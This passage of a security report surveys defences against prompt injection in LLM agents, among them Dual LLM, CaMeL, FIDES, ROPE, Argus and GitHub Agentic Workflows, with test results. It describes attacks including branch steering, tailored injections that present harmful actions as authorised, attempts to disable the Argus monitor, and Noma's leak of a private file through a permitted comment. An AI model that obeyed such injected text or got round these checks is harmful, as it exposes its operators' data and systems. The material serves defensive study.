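Kim and colleagues tested Flowsh with GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 office tasks, three times each. With nobody available to approve exceptions, the agent completed all 18 runs that used only trusted data and all six that mixed untrusted data with public data, but only six of the 27 that mixed untrusted data with confidential data. With an approver who never made a mistake, it completed 21 of those 27. Without approvals, none of the 40 attacks succeeded, even though the test let the attacker dictate everything the model wrote after the injected text reached it. These results fit Meta's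 rule well, because tasks that stayed within two properties ran unattended and most of those that needed all three required a supervisor.

The label is useful only if it is applied correctly. In the researchers' example settings, package registries count as trusted, but anyone can upload a package to a public registry, as the Pandex researchers did. An agent could therefore install a hostile package from one and still be labeled trusted. *MemLineage* (2026) warns of another weakness, which is that someone who can write to the agent's memory can change its labels if they have no cryptographic protection.

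Deciding how far a label should spread is also hard. Models paraphrase and combine what they read, and *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) notes that labels can get lost when they do. Treating everything derived from untrusted text as untrusted is safer but could block much of an agent's useful work. *AgentKernel* (2026) describes labels for whole sessions as unusable for this reason, since a single web excerpt would taint everything the session remembers. It instead labels each remembered item by its source, while acknowledging that an attacker may be able to disguise that source. Flowsh takes the more cautious approach of giving each file a single label, so one visitor's text in a server log would make the entire log untrusted.

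More and more of an agent's files will carry the label unless someone can remove it. *PerMIT* (2026) allows one way to do so. The system shows the user the exact stored text, and if the user accepts it, the system makes a trusted copy and leaves the original labelled. At the dental company, an engineer would have to read the night's notes before the morning session could act on them.

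## The case for separating the part that reads from the part that acts

If an engineer has to read all of the night's notes before the morning session can use them, the assistant saves little work. The dental company could skip most of that reading if a ticket could affect the details of a repair but never which repair the assistant makes.

Several designs assume that hostile text will fool the model that reads it, and they prevent that model's output from determining which action the system takes. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) argue that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, it must be impossible for that input to trigger an action with harmful side effects. They doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can give reliable guarantees, so they look for narrower agents that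 can.

Meta's Rule of Two removes one of three properties from the whole session. These designs let one task keep all three but divide them among separate parts, so that no single model both reads strangers' text and has tools.

### Two models and a controller

Willison (2023) proposed the basic version of this separation in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*. A privileged model takes the user's request, plans the work and calls tools, but never sees untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text and has no tools. A controller, which is an ordinary program, sits between them, runs the tools and stores the results under names such as VAR1.

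Suppose a user requests a summary of their latest email. The privileged model issues a command to fetch the email, which the controller stores as VAR1. The privileged model then issues a command to summarize VAR1. The controller passes the email's text to the quarantined model, stores the summary as VAR2 and reports only that VAR2 is ready. The privileged model then issues a command to show VAR2 to the user. Throughout, the privileged model receives only the variable names, not the email or its summary. If the email contains an instruction to delete the inbox, only the quarantined model reads it, and that model can't delete anything.

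Willison allows one exception. The controller may show the privileged model an answer from the quarantined model if ordinary code can confirm that the answer belongs to a fixed set, such as a list of categories. The privileged model must refer to free text by a variable name without seeing it, because a hijacked quarantined model can write a new injection into its answer.

At Cline, this design would have given issues written by the public to a model that couldn't run commands. An attacker could still have made Cline's job post a foolish reply, but couldn't have used Khan's route to the shared cache, which began with running code.

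Willison nevertheless called the proposal "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a later feature that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model would undo the protection. The design also treats everything the user types as trusted, so it fails if an attacker tricks the user into pasting in malicious text.

Two years later, the Google DeepMind paper *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* described another weakness. Willison (2025) recounts its example in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. A user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and says that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The privileged model plans the right steps, but the quarantined model has to find the address. If an attacker has tampered with the notes, the quarantined model may return the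 attacker's address, and the assistant will send the document there.

On a server, the same weakness can lead to code execution. An engineer might ask the assistant to install whichever plug-in a ticket recommends. The privileged model plans to read the ticket, find the plug-in's name and install it. An attacker who writes the ticket only has to name their own package. The assistant then carries out exactly the steps the engineer asked for, and the server runs the attacker's code.

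### How CaMeL tracks each value

DeepMind's solution is CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning". The privileged model writes its entire plan as a program in a restricted version of Python, using only the user's request and a list of tools. A purpose-built interpreter then runs the program and makes the tool calls. When the plan needs a fact from untrusted text, the program calls the quarantined model and specifies the form of the answer, such as an email address.

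The interpreter labels every value in the program. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains that the labels record where a value came from and who may read it. CaMeL's designers call these labels capabilities, though not in Hardy's sense. A value derived from other values inherits their labels, so an address that the quarantined model finds in an untrusted email is also untrusted.

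Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short piece of code written in advance for that tool. The policy checks the call's arguments and their labels, then allows or denies the call. In Willison's example, the assistant may send email to an address the user has already approved, but must ask before using any other. Bob's document would not go to the attacker unless the user agreed.

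Reading is easier than planning, so the CaMeL paper suggests using a smaller model for the quarantined part, perhaps one that runs on the user's own machine. The smaller model's poor resistance to injection matters less because the design already assumes that injections will compromise the reader.

### A server task, step by step

Suppose the dental company rebuilds its assistant on CaMeL. An engineer asks it to read ticket 5512 and, if Elm Street Dental can't upload its X-rays because the files are too large, to raise that clinic's upload limit to the size it needs. The privileged model sees only this request and the list of tools, and writes a program with four steps:

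1. Fetch ticket 5512.
2. Ask the quarantined model whether the ticket reports uploads failing because of file size. The answer must be yes or no.
3. Ask the quarantined model what size the clinic needs. The answer must be a whole number of megabytes.
4. If the answer to step 2 was yes, call the tool that changes upload limits, giving it the name Elm Street Dental and the number from step 3.

The company's policy for this tool requires the clinic's name to come from an engineer. It accepts a number from a ticket only if the number is between 50 and 500.

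Anyone can fill in the support form, so suppose an attacker uses ticket 5512 to tell the assistant to add a program to the server's start-up settings. The privileged model has already finished the plan and never receives the ticket's text. The ticket may fully deceive the quarantined model, but that model has no tools and can answer only with yes, no or a number. The interpreter carries out the plan, which has no step that changes the start-up settings, so the attack fails.

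The attacker does control the quarantined model's two answers, and can use them to influence the result.

| Part of the action | Where it comes from | What a hostile ticket can do |
|---|---|---|
| Which tool runs | The engineer's request | Nothing |
| Which clinic it affects | The engineer's request | Nothing |
| The new limit | The quarantined model | Choose any number from 50 to 500 |
| Whether the change happens | The quarantined model | Cause it or prevent it |

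At worst, one clinic gets the wrong upload limit or doesn't get the change it needs.

This result depends on the wording of the request and on the tool. If the engineer had written "the clinic that sent ticket 5512", the clinic's name would have come from the form, and the policy would have blocked the call. If the assistant could only edit the whole configuration file, the plan would have to insert an answer from the quarantined model into that file. A number would be fairly safe there, but free text might become a setting that launches a program. Someone at the company would have to foresee this and set the policy to keep free text from tickets out of the file.

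### What CaMeL guarantees

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), which two of CaMeL's designers co-wrote, calls CaMeL's central guarantee control flow integrity. The planner alone determines which tool calls can run, in what order and under what conditions. This holds even if an attacker dictates everything the quarantined model writes, provided that no untrusted text reaches the planner.

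The guarantee doesn't cover the arguments of those calls, or the answers that decide which branch of the plan the program follows. CaMeL limits both through policies that people have to write and maintain. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, is nervous about any system that requires ordinary users to do that.

CaMeL also can't plan a task whose steps appear in the untrusted text. An engineer can't ask it to "do whatever the ticket says", because the planner would have to read the ticket to know what to do.

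Troubleshooting is a partial exception, because a planner can write a branch for each fault it expects. But the more branches a plan has, the more choices an attacker may be able to influence. Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen, whose planners must prepare for many situations they can't see. Plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with about four in AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark of simulated office, travel and banking tasks.

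The researchers then attacked the agent using what they call branch steering. The agent's plan included steps for handling a routine pop-up, so an advertisement on a web page that imitated one led it to the attacker's site. The researchers had left out CaMeL's policies, because a click on a screen has no fixed meaning that a policy could check. Server tools usually have clearer meanings, but an attacker could still steer a plan that uses them. If a plan restarts a server for one fault and restores yesterday's backup for another, anyone who can write to the log may be able to choose which happens.

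CaMeL's policies also examine only one call at a time, just before it happens. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a rule that an agent must have the incident response team's approval before it isolates a computer from the network. If the plan has no approval step, CaMeL discovers this only when it reaches the isolation, possibly after a long investigation. Their extension, CaMeLoT, checks the whole plan before any tool runs. It turns the program into a map of possible states, and a model checker, a program that searches such maps exhaustively, looks for a route that breaks a rule. They write this rule as

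Always(isolated(host) ⇒ IR_approval(host, isolation))

The approval must exist in every state where the computer is isolated. CaMeLoT can also require that something eventually happens, such as a ticket being closed. On servers, a similar rule could require any plan that takes a machine out of service to put it back. When the checker finds a violation, it returns the route that broke the rule, and the planner tries to repair the program. The map simplifies loops by including behaviour the program doesn't have, so CaMeLoT may reject some safe plans.

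The labels can also miss some flows of information. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) shows that CaMeL updates a value's label only when the program changes the value. If a program leaves a value unchanged because of a secret, that also reveals something about the secret, but the label doesn't record it. The paper also shows that CaMeL could leak a secret one bit at a time by retrying failed plans. Both leaks expose data but don't let an outsider add a step to the plan, so they matter more for data theft than for code execution.

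Garby and colleagues note that CaMeL has no mathematical proof that its tracking is sound. They built an alternative with a computer-checked proof that it enforces its labels correctly, but people still have to choose labels and policies that rule out the harmful actions. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, their agent resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 attacked runs.

CaMeL's guarantee also becomes harder to apply when agents work together. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) considers a database agent that works for an orchestrating agent. An injection stored in the database reaches both agents as tool output, which CaMeL treats as untrusted. Requests between agents are riskier. If one agent copied an attacker's sentence from a ticket into a request, and the receiving agent treated that request as coming from its user, the attacker's text would reach the receiving agent's planner.

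### FIDES and planning one step at a time

CaMeL's planner has to commit to a program before anyone knows what is wrong with the server. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents Microsoft's FIDES, which lets the planner choose each step after the previous one has finished. FIDES builds on an older technique that labels data by origin and sensitivity, and checks the labels before the data may influence an action.

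A FIDES label can list everyone who might have written a piece of data and everyone who may read it. When the agent combines two pieces, *x* and *y*, the result gets the labels

writers(*xy*) = writers(*x*) ∪ writers(*y*)

readers(*xy*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*)

When two pieces of text are combined, anyone who could have influenced either one could have influenced the result, and only people allowed to read both may read it. If an engineer's note quotes a support ticket, the combined text counts as something a stranger could have written. A simpler labeling scheme marks text only as trusted or untrusted, and as public or secret.

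When a tool returns untrusted data, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name, much as Willison's controller does. The planner can pass the variable to another tool or ask a quarantined model about it. It can also read the variable's contents, but everything it decides afterwards counts as untrusted. Under the strictest policy, FIDES allows a consequential tool call only if both the decision to make it and all of its arguments are trusted. A looser policy might let an agent send a message containing untrusted text, as long as the recipient is trusted.

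FIDES can also restrict the form of the quarantined model's answer and include that form in the label. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit, and a choice from *n* options carries at most log₂ *n* bits. That is too little to hold an injection, so a policy may let the planner read the answer and act on it. At the dental company, the quarantined model could assign each ticket one of four faults, and the planner could then decide what to do about it.

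However, the number of bits is a poor guide to the possible harm. A choice among four faults carries two bits, but if the planner responds to one of them by restoring an old backup, a stranger could use those two bits to make the company lose a day's appointments.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. Against an ordinary agent, 152 injections succeeded. With its policy checks off, FIDES reduced this to 21 by hiding untrusted text in variables. Some attacks still succeeded because the planner sometimes opened a variable and followed instructions it found there. With the checks on, none succeeded. AgentDojo's automatic scoring recorded three successes, but the researchers examined and rejected them.

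The researchers labelled a field untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, which gave FIDES nearly ideal labels. A company can't do that, because it doesn't know where the next attack will come from. The researchers' formal guarantee rules out forbidden direct flows of data, but an observer may still learn something from the order in which the agent calls its tools. They think preventing that as well would restrict agents too much.

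Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced in May that FIDES was available in Agent Framework, the company's toolkit for building agents. Microsoft has also described prototypes for GitHub Copilot's command-line agent. One of its scenarios is theft through a public GitHub issue, the same kind of attack Willison used to illustrate the lethal trifecta.

Labels become harder to keep correct as people extend a product. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) warn in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* that the deployed version of FIDES treats data as trusted if someone forgets to label it. If the dental company connected a new log viewer and forgot to label its output, visitors' text would look like the company's own.

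### Six patterns, and which suit server agents

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six design patterns. Willison's two-model design is one of them, and CaMeL is an example of another. The patterns offer quite different levels of protection to an agent that can change servers.

| Pattern | How it works | Use for an agent with write access |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Good for a short menu of repairs |
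| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading anything untrusted | Good only if each tool is narrow |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each item and returns a restricted answer, and another step combines the answers | Good for sorting tickets and logs |
| Dual LLM | A model with tools handles untrusted text only by name | Good if the reader's answers are restricted |
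| Code-then-execute | The model writes its plan as a program, as in CaMeL | Good for longer tasks, if policies check the arguments |
| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's request before the model writes its reply | Little, because it mainly protects against hostile users |

The action selector is the simplest to make safe. If an engineer asks for a repair in ordinary language and the model only matches the request to an action on a menu, the model reads no outsider's text. But if the company feeds tickets to the selector, strangers can choose from the menu, so it should contain only actions the company would let any stranger trigger, which excludes restarting a server.

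Plan-then-execute protects less than it appears to when the tools are general. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues discuss a file-organising assistant that commits to using only two ordinary commands, one to find files and one to move them. An injection could still make it find sensitive files and move them to a public network drive.

With map-reduce, the assistant could give each file to a separate model that returns only whether the file matches the user's request. A hostile file can still make that model misclassify it, but it can't affect how the assistant treats the other files. The dental company could process its tickets the same way, so that one hostile ticket couldn't distort the whole morning summary.

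The safest design for a coding agent in "Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections" is a dual LLM with very strict formatting. A quarantined model reads outside documentation and turns it into a formal description of the software's functions, with names limited to, for example, 30 characters. The coding agent sees only this description. The recommendation to run a disguised program in AI Now's doctored documentation would have been unlikely to survive this conversion. But a tampered library could still do harm when the agent ran its code, and the agent would lose the explanations and examples that make documentation useful.

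### The OpenClaw test

Cheng and Tsao, of the security company Trend Micro, give the clearest measurement of what separation adds in *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw* (2026). Their tests used OpenClaw, the assistant that the intruder's release of Cline installed, and attacks from a Microsoft contest in which people tried to make an email assistant send unauthorised messages.

The contest had collected 461,640 attempts. After removing failures and duplicates, Cheng and Tsao had 22,899 attacks, which they tried on a single OpenClaw agent running GPT-5 mini. The agent resisted 97 percent of them with no added defence. The researchers used the 649 that succeeded to test two changes, separately and together.

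The first change split the agent in two. A reading agent saw the emails but could only save a summary, while an acting agent could send email but saw only the summary. The second change required the summary to follow a fixed structure, with fields for the sender, the subject, a summary of the body and any action items.

| Set-up | Successful attacks | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 649 of 649 | 100% |
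| Single agent, structured summary | 92 of 649 | 14.18% |
| Two agents, unstructured summary | 2 of 649 | 0.31% |
| Two agents, structured summary | 0 of 649 | 0% |

Separating the agents clearly accounted for most of the drop in successful attacks. The difference between two successes and none is too small to show that the structure reduced them further. Even if the 649 attacks were a random sample of similar attacks, zero successes would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.46 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

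The attack success rate against the single agent is 100 percent because the researchers chose attacks that had already worked against it. Models don't always respond the same way, so some of the 649 attacks might have failed on a second attempt against the same agent. This could exaggerate the benefit of each change, but it is unlikely to explain a fall from 649 successes to two.

The more serious limitation is that the attacks targeted a single agent. The contestants wanted to persuade a model that could itself send email, so they had no reason to write text that would remain in a summary and then persuade a second model. Cheng and Tsao did not test attacks designed to do that.

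The researchers did find signs that such attacks might work. In the full set-up, 63.7 percent of the reading agent's summaries contained some of the injected content. A filter checked for email addresses, fragments of tool calls and common injection phrases, but the researchers had set it only to record what it found, so every summary went through. The acting agent received injected content hundreds of times but never sent the message the attackers wanted.

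The zero therefore depends partly on the acting agent's judgement. The reading agent cannot send email, whatever it reads, because it lacks the tool. But the acting agent has the tool and reads text that an attacker has influenced, which Willison's design forbids.

A hijacked reading agent could mislead an acting agent on a server through the permitted fields. Suppose the dental company's reading agent writes under "action items" that a clinic needs a certain software package. This looks like any other maintenance request, so an acting agent that handles maintenance may have no reason to refuse. The company could replace that field with a choice from a list of known faults, and have the acting agent check the server's own measurements before it changes anything. An attacker could still report a fault that doesn't exist, but couldn't name a package to install.

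### Attackers who know the defence

Narisetty and colleagues argue that researchers are repeating an old mistake by testing these designs on fixed sets of attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* showed how misleading such tests were for defences that rely on recognising hostile text. An attacker who knows how CaMeL works would try to do harm through the steps already in its plan rather than add a new one.

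They ran a small test on Progent, a system that checks each tool call against a set of rules. A language model writes the rules and can loosen them during a task, so the researchers wrote injections that presented the harmful action as routine and already authorised. Standard attacks succeeded 25.8 percent of the time without Progent and 4.2 percent with it. The tailored attack succeeded less often, at 2.6 percent.

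This is somewhat encouraging, but the milder wording may also have made the agent less likely to obey, and the test used one small, weak model. Narisetty and colleagues also sell security tools based on this kind of defence, though they describe their result as preliminary and leave testing against stronger attacks for later work.

*ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports a more demanding test, of a system that works differently from CaMeL and FIDES. ROPE lets a single agent read everything and choose its steps freely, but checks the origin of the values it uses. Before the task starts, a language model that sees only trusted input decides which of three origins are acceptable for each sensitive argument: the user's request, a source that the user named and the system can authenticate, or protected records such as a log of the user's own transactions. When the agent calls a tool that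 changes something, ordinary code checks that the value of each sensitive argument appears in full in text from an accepted origin.

With this check, ROPE blocks the installation of a package whose name appears only in a hostile ticket, however the attacker words it. Ma and colleagues prove that a value found only in text an attacker could write can't reach an argument protected by the check. On AgentDyn, a benchmark of changing and open-ended tasks, attacks succeeded 49.6 percent of the time against an undefended agent using GPT-4o mini. With ROPE, the rate was 0.2 to 0.3 percent across four models. An automated attacker that adapted its injections to ROPE gained little.

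In the upload task, ROPE would accept Elm Street Dental as the clinic because the engineer named it. If the company had marked the new limit as sensitive, ROPE would reject the number, since anyone can fill in the support form. If clinics had to log in to submit tickets, the engineer could name Elm Street Dental as a source and ROPE would accept the number. But an attacker who took over the clinic's account could then supply the number too.

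An attacker may also want an action that needs no new value, such as restarting a server the engineer has mentioned. ROPE can block such an action by default and allow it only when a request calls for it. But someone first has to list every tool that changes something and every argument that could do harm. For server agents, that list must include less obvious targets such as build scripts and, at Cline, the shared cache.

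## The case for limiting what a hijacked agent can reach

Filters, plans and labels all depend on someone foreseeing which tools, files and settings an attacker could misuse. Engineers who favour containment expect to miss some, so they assume an attacker will one day control everything the agent does, and they use ordinary security measures to limit the damage.

Administrators already limit what other software can reach. A web server may have a flaw that nobody has found yet, so they run it under an account that can't read the payroll files. The same restriction works on an agent, however persuasive the injected text is.

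### Estimating the damage in advance

OpenAI makes the strongest statement of this view in its August 2026 guide for enterprises, which calls instructions on their own "a weak defense". It asks security teams to estimate three things for each agent:

- The reachable surface is everything the agent can access, do or contact.
- The effective blast radius is the harm that remains possible once the company's controls are in force.
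- The maximum completed effect is the worst outcome the agent can bring about before an independent decision must allow the next step.

Suppose the dental software company's assistant can change any server, but only through a tool that accepts a memory limit between two fixed values. Its reachable surface covers every server. An attacker could only slow the servers down, so its blast radius is much smaller, but the maximum completed effect is still slow service for all 9,000 practices. The company could reduce that effect to one slow server by making the tool refuse further requests after changing a server until a separate program confirms that the server is healthy.

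Giving an agent read access can also do lasting harm. OpenAI describes an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies, which go out only after independent approval. The approval limits what the agent can send in a reply, but the agent has already read the customers' records and may be able to disclose them through another permitted route.

OpenAI illustrates good containment with a coding agent that a developer has asked to fix a bug. The repository contains hostile instructions to install an unapproved dependency and disable a security test. The agent may read the code, run approved tests and open a draft pull request, but it can't merge the request or deploy code to production. Even if the agent obeys the instructions, the repository's rules should block both changes. The agent may still waste time or propose something harmful, but it can't approve its own proposal.

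### The step that each control stops

A sandbox takes effect after the agent has requested a command. The command still runs, but it can't reach the rest of the server, so the attacker's program has little to work on. OpenAI cautions that a harness, the software that connects a model to its tools, doesn't provide a sandbox by itself. The company running the agent can also delete the machine after each job, so the attacker's program can't remain there for the next one. Deleting the machine doesn't retrieve data the program has already sent or undo changes it made elsewhere.

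Short-lived credentials limit what an attacker can do with a stolen password or token. OpenAI recommends giving each task its own token, tied to the agent and to whoever requested the work. The agent's software exchanges this token for a credential that works briefly, on one system and for one kind of action. A separate service holds the credential outside the model's context, so an injection can't make the model reveal it. If Cline's npm token had expired within an hour, an intruder who stole it in early February couldn't have used it on the 17th.

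Hiding a credential from an agent doesn't stop the agent from using it. GitHub keeps the key for its agents' language model in a separate program that forwards their requests. GitHub's *Security Architecture* warns that code already running beside the agent can send requests through this program too. OpenAI points out that stopping an agent and revoking its authority are separate operations, so a token the agent has passed to another service may still work after the agent has stopped.

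Restrictions on outbound connections stop an attacker from collecting data, sending further commands and downloading more code, but they are only as good as the list of permitted addresses. The list for OpenAI's Codex once included a domain where anyone could rent a server.

A company can also cut off an agent's external access entirely. Like the other controls, this limits what an agent can do if it goes wrong without an attacker, which a filter for hostile text can't do. But an operations agent still has to connect to the systems it manages.

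The affected system can also enforce limits itself. OpenAI advises companies to place each control as close as possible to the effect it limits, so a payment system should enforce spending limits and a repository should reject unsafe changes. This also protects against changes in the agent's tools. A connector that can only read today may gain the ability to write after an update, and nobody at the company may notice. If the server gives the agent's account read-only access, the updated connector still can't write to it.

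### Checks in the operating system

An injection can reach a tool by many routes, but a program on the agent's machine must go through the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open a file or contact another computer. Kashyap and colleagues built Argus, a defence at the kernel that attaches to an existing agent without changes to the model or the agent's code.

Argus first works out what the user has authorised. A language model reads only the user's request and lists the files and sites named in it. Ordinary code then discards any entry that doesn't appear word for word in the request. If the user asks for a summary of a report, the agent may read the report but not delete it. The agent may also work freely in its own folder and use places that an administrator has approved, such as a package registry.

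Argus then holds certain operations until it has checked them. These include sending data over the network, changing files outside the agent's folder and deleting files that existed before the session. If the permissions don't cover an operation, a second language model judges whether the task needs it. Argus blocks the operation unless that model approves with a confidence of at least 0.7. Argus also marks any program that has read a password file or received data from one. A marked program can't send data even to an approved registry without this extra check.

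When Argus blocks something, it kills only the program responsible. The agent sees that a command has failed and can try another way to finish the job. After ten blocks, Argus ends the session.

The researchers tested Argus with 126 attacks in which agents ran real commands. They judged each attack by the trace it left, such as a particular file, rather than by Argus's own assessment. They ran every attack five times on each model and counted it as successful if it worked at least once.

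| Model | Attack success without Argus | Attack success with Argus |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 97.3% | 44.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | 56.8% | 36.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55.9% | 27.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.1% | 0% |

The table leaves out 15 attacks that tried to shut Argus down, because they have no target when Argus isn't running. None disabled it. Kashyap and colleagues give a lower figure of 38.9 percent for GPT-5.1 with Argus, but that figure includes these 15 attacks and their figure for GPT-5.1 without Argus does not. They also report that, on average, 74.1 percent of attacks failed with Argus in place, but this includes attacks that the models refused on their own. About 45 percent failed with no defence.

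Argus did best against attacks that made the agent run an attacker's commands. On GPT-5.1, all 15 of these attacks worked without Argus and none worked with it. The other three models already refused nearly all of them, so this result comes mostly from one model. Argus did much worse when the attack resembled normal work. Attacks that used search results to redirect data still succeeded 80 percent of the time on GPT-5.1 and 60 percent on GLM-5.2. Six other attacks probed Argus's rules directly, and Argus reduced their success only on Opus 4.7.

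False alarms also varied by model. Argus raised a false alarm in 12 of 43 harmless runs with GLM-5.2, but in none with GPT-5.1 or Opus 4.7. The agents still finished almost as many tasks as before, because a false alarm usually stopped one command rather than the whole session.

Argus records unfamiliar programs and controls what they can send or change outside the agent's folder, but it does not guarantee that it will stop them from starting. It also does not guarantee protection against an attack that uses only operations the user has authorised, such as writing the wrong content into a file the user asked the agent to edit.

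### How GitHub separates requests from changes

GitHub designed Agentic Workflows, a service for automating work on code repositories, on the assumption that the agent may act against its owner's interests. It released the service as a public preview in June (GitHub, 2026). The owner describes a task, such as sorting new issues, in ordinary language, and GitHub's software converts this into a series of separate jobs with fixed permissions.

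GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) explains why the company didn't simply add an agent to its existing automation service, GitHub Actions. By default, everything in one of that service's jobs shares the same access. An agent that can run commands could search the machine for keys, then post them on the web or in a public comment. Agentic Workflows splits the work into four stages:

1. A preparation stage checks whether the person who triggered the workflow has permission to do so, and cleans the text that triggered it.
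2. The agent reads the repository and does its work with read-only permissions. It can't change anything on GitHub, so it records the changes it wants as structured requests.
3. After the agent has finished, a detection job examines the requests for leaked secrets, malicious code and signs of prompt injection. It can't write to the repository either.
4. If the detection job approves, separate jobs carry out the requests. Each has only the permission it needs, so the job that posts comments can't change code.

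The cleaning in the first stage removes links to unapproved sites and makes web formatting harmless, but it doesn't reliably remove injections. Microsoft (2026) reports finding prompt injection attempts in public repositories, including instructions inside HTML comments, which browsers don't display. GitHub's cleaning changes the symbols around these comments to ordinary brackets but leaves the words, so the agent still reads them. The filter by author, which GitHub applies to public repositories by default, does more to keep strangers' text out.

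During the second stage, the agent runs in a container, a kind of sandbox, on a disposable machine. A firewall lets it contact only approved addresses. Coding agents need compilers and other software that would be awkward to reinstall inside the container, so GitHub lets the agent use the host machine's copies and hides selected parts of the file system. GitHub acknowledges that this is a compromise between security and usefulness. The agent might still be able to read a key saved in a part GitHub didn't hide.

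The detection job is the weakest barrier if used alone. According to GitHub's *Threat Detection*, the job uses the same AI engine as the agent by default, so the same text may fool both. Owners can choose a different engine, add conventional security scanners or turn detection off. If the job crashes, GitHub discards the agent's requests.

The final stage doesn't depend on a model's judgement. To propose a code change, the agent writes a patch, a file that lists the lines to add and remove. A separate job applies the patch to a new branch and opens a pull request. According to a May 2026 version of GitHub's *Safe Outputs (Pull Requests)*, the request is a draft by default and the agent can't change that. The job rejects patches that touch dependency lists, pipeline definitions or the instruction files that other agents read. These are the files where an ordinary edit can most easily lead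 to code execution.

Opening the pull request also doesn't start the project's build pipeline by default. If it did, the pipeline might run the attacker's code before anyone had read it, and preventing the agent from merging would protect very little.

| What a hijacked agent tries to do | Result under GitHub's default settings |
|---|---|
| Change the project's main code directly | Fails, because the agent has read-only permissions |
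| Alter a dependency list or the build pipeline | The write job refuses the patch |
| Send data to an unapproved address | The firewall blocks the connection |
| Flood the project with issues | The write job opens at most one per run |
| Hide a flaw in ordinary source code | Becomes a draft pull request unless the detection job notices |

An attacker who wants to run code on users' machines must therefore rely mainly on patches, the last row of the table. A patch can fix the reported bug and also weaken a password check, and it has the same format as an honest repair. It does damage only if the project accepts it.

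Owners can give up some of this protection. A November 2026 version of GitHub's *Safe Outputs* lists an experimental option that merges pull requests automatically once they satisfy the project's rules, so a harmful patch would only need to pass those rules to be merged.

### A leak through a permitted comment

The security company Noma showed in July 2026 that an agent can do serious damage without exceeding its permissions. SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026) describes a workflow that read newly assigned issues and replied with a comment. The workflow could also read the organisation's other repositories, including private ones. Noma opened a public issue that looked like a request from a sales executive. In response, the agent copied a file from a private repository into a public comment.

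Noma got past GitHub's safeguards against this by trying variations of its text. The separation between reading and writing worked as designed, since the agent only requested a comment, which the workflow allowed. A filter for known passwords and keys would have found nothing to remove in the private file, which was an ordinary description of a project.

The workflow's owner made the leak possible by giving the agent more access than it needed. GitHub says an agent can read other repositories if the owner adds an access token for them. Without that token, the injection could at worst have made the agent post a foolish comment. According to SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability Exposes GitHub Agentic Workflows to Prompt Injection*, Noma recommends giving agents the minimum permissions and restricting what they can post publicly.

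GitHub has also described a rule that would have prevented the leak. GitHub labels data by secrecy as well as by author, and the rule lets an agent write only to places at least as restricted as what it has read. An agent that had opened a private file could then reply in the private repository but not in a public one.

### When two environments share something

A sandbox protects a production system only if that system doesn't later trust the sandbox's output. At Cline, the publishing job would collect the altered files from the shared cache, so an attacker's code didn't have to escape the agent's machine.

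Separate caches would have closed that route. Separate accounts would also have helped, since the credentials for Cline's nightly test version could publish its main release too. A company can also build its releases in a job that takes nothing from earlier jobs and holds the only credentials for publishing them. An attacker who controls the agent's job, or even the nightly build, then can't publish to ordinary users.

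GitHub had to add a similar separation to Agentic Workflows, where agents can keep data between runs. A run that may read text from newcomers can no longer read data stored by a run restricted to accepted changes. GitHub also discards stored data when the owner changes the rules about whose text an agent may read. Data stored before GitHub added the separation had no record of its origin, so GitHub discarded that too.

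To find such connections, an engineer has to list everything the agent's environment can write to and check what reads it afterwards. Caches and shared storage, like the cloud storage the IBM team reached, are easy to miss because people set them up to save time and don't think of them as permissions.

Some sharing is deliberate. A coding agent is useful only if its patch can leave the sandbox and enter the real project. The company can restrict the patch's format, its size and which files it changes, but it still accepts a patch that an attacker may have written.

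### Agents that administer production

An agent that repairs production servers can't work in a sandbox that blocks access to them. The dental company could put its assistant on a disposable machine with a strict firewall, but the firewall would have to let the assistant contact the servers' management interface. A ticket containing malicious instructions could then make the assistant send a harmful request to that interface.

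Checks on the assistant's own machine are little help here. Argus controls which addresses a program may contact, but doesn't check what the program sends. Requests to restart a server and to wipe it would both go to the same approved address, so the management interface has to distinguish them and refuse the wipe.

The company can make that interface quite narrow by giving the assistant a credential that works for one server and expires after half an hour, and by letting it launch only software that the engineers have already approved. An outsider then couldn't use the assistant to run a program of their own. They might still get it to bring back an old approved version with a known security flaw, or restart a server at the busiest time of day. Either request could look like a sensible response to a fault.

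Each further restriction removes some of these possibilities but also prevents some repairs. The company can't simply forbid the assistant from restoring an old version, because it may need to do so when the new one has a serious bug. OpenAI advises companies to set a fixed limit on production changes, require approval and have a recovery plan. For repairs above the limit, the assistant can only request approval, and a stranger's ticket may have shaped the reasons it gives the approver.

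## Whether human approval is a real barrier

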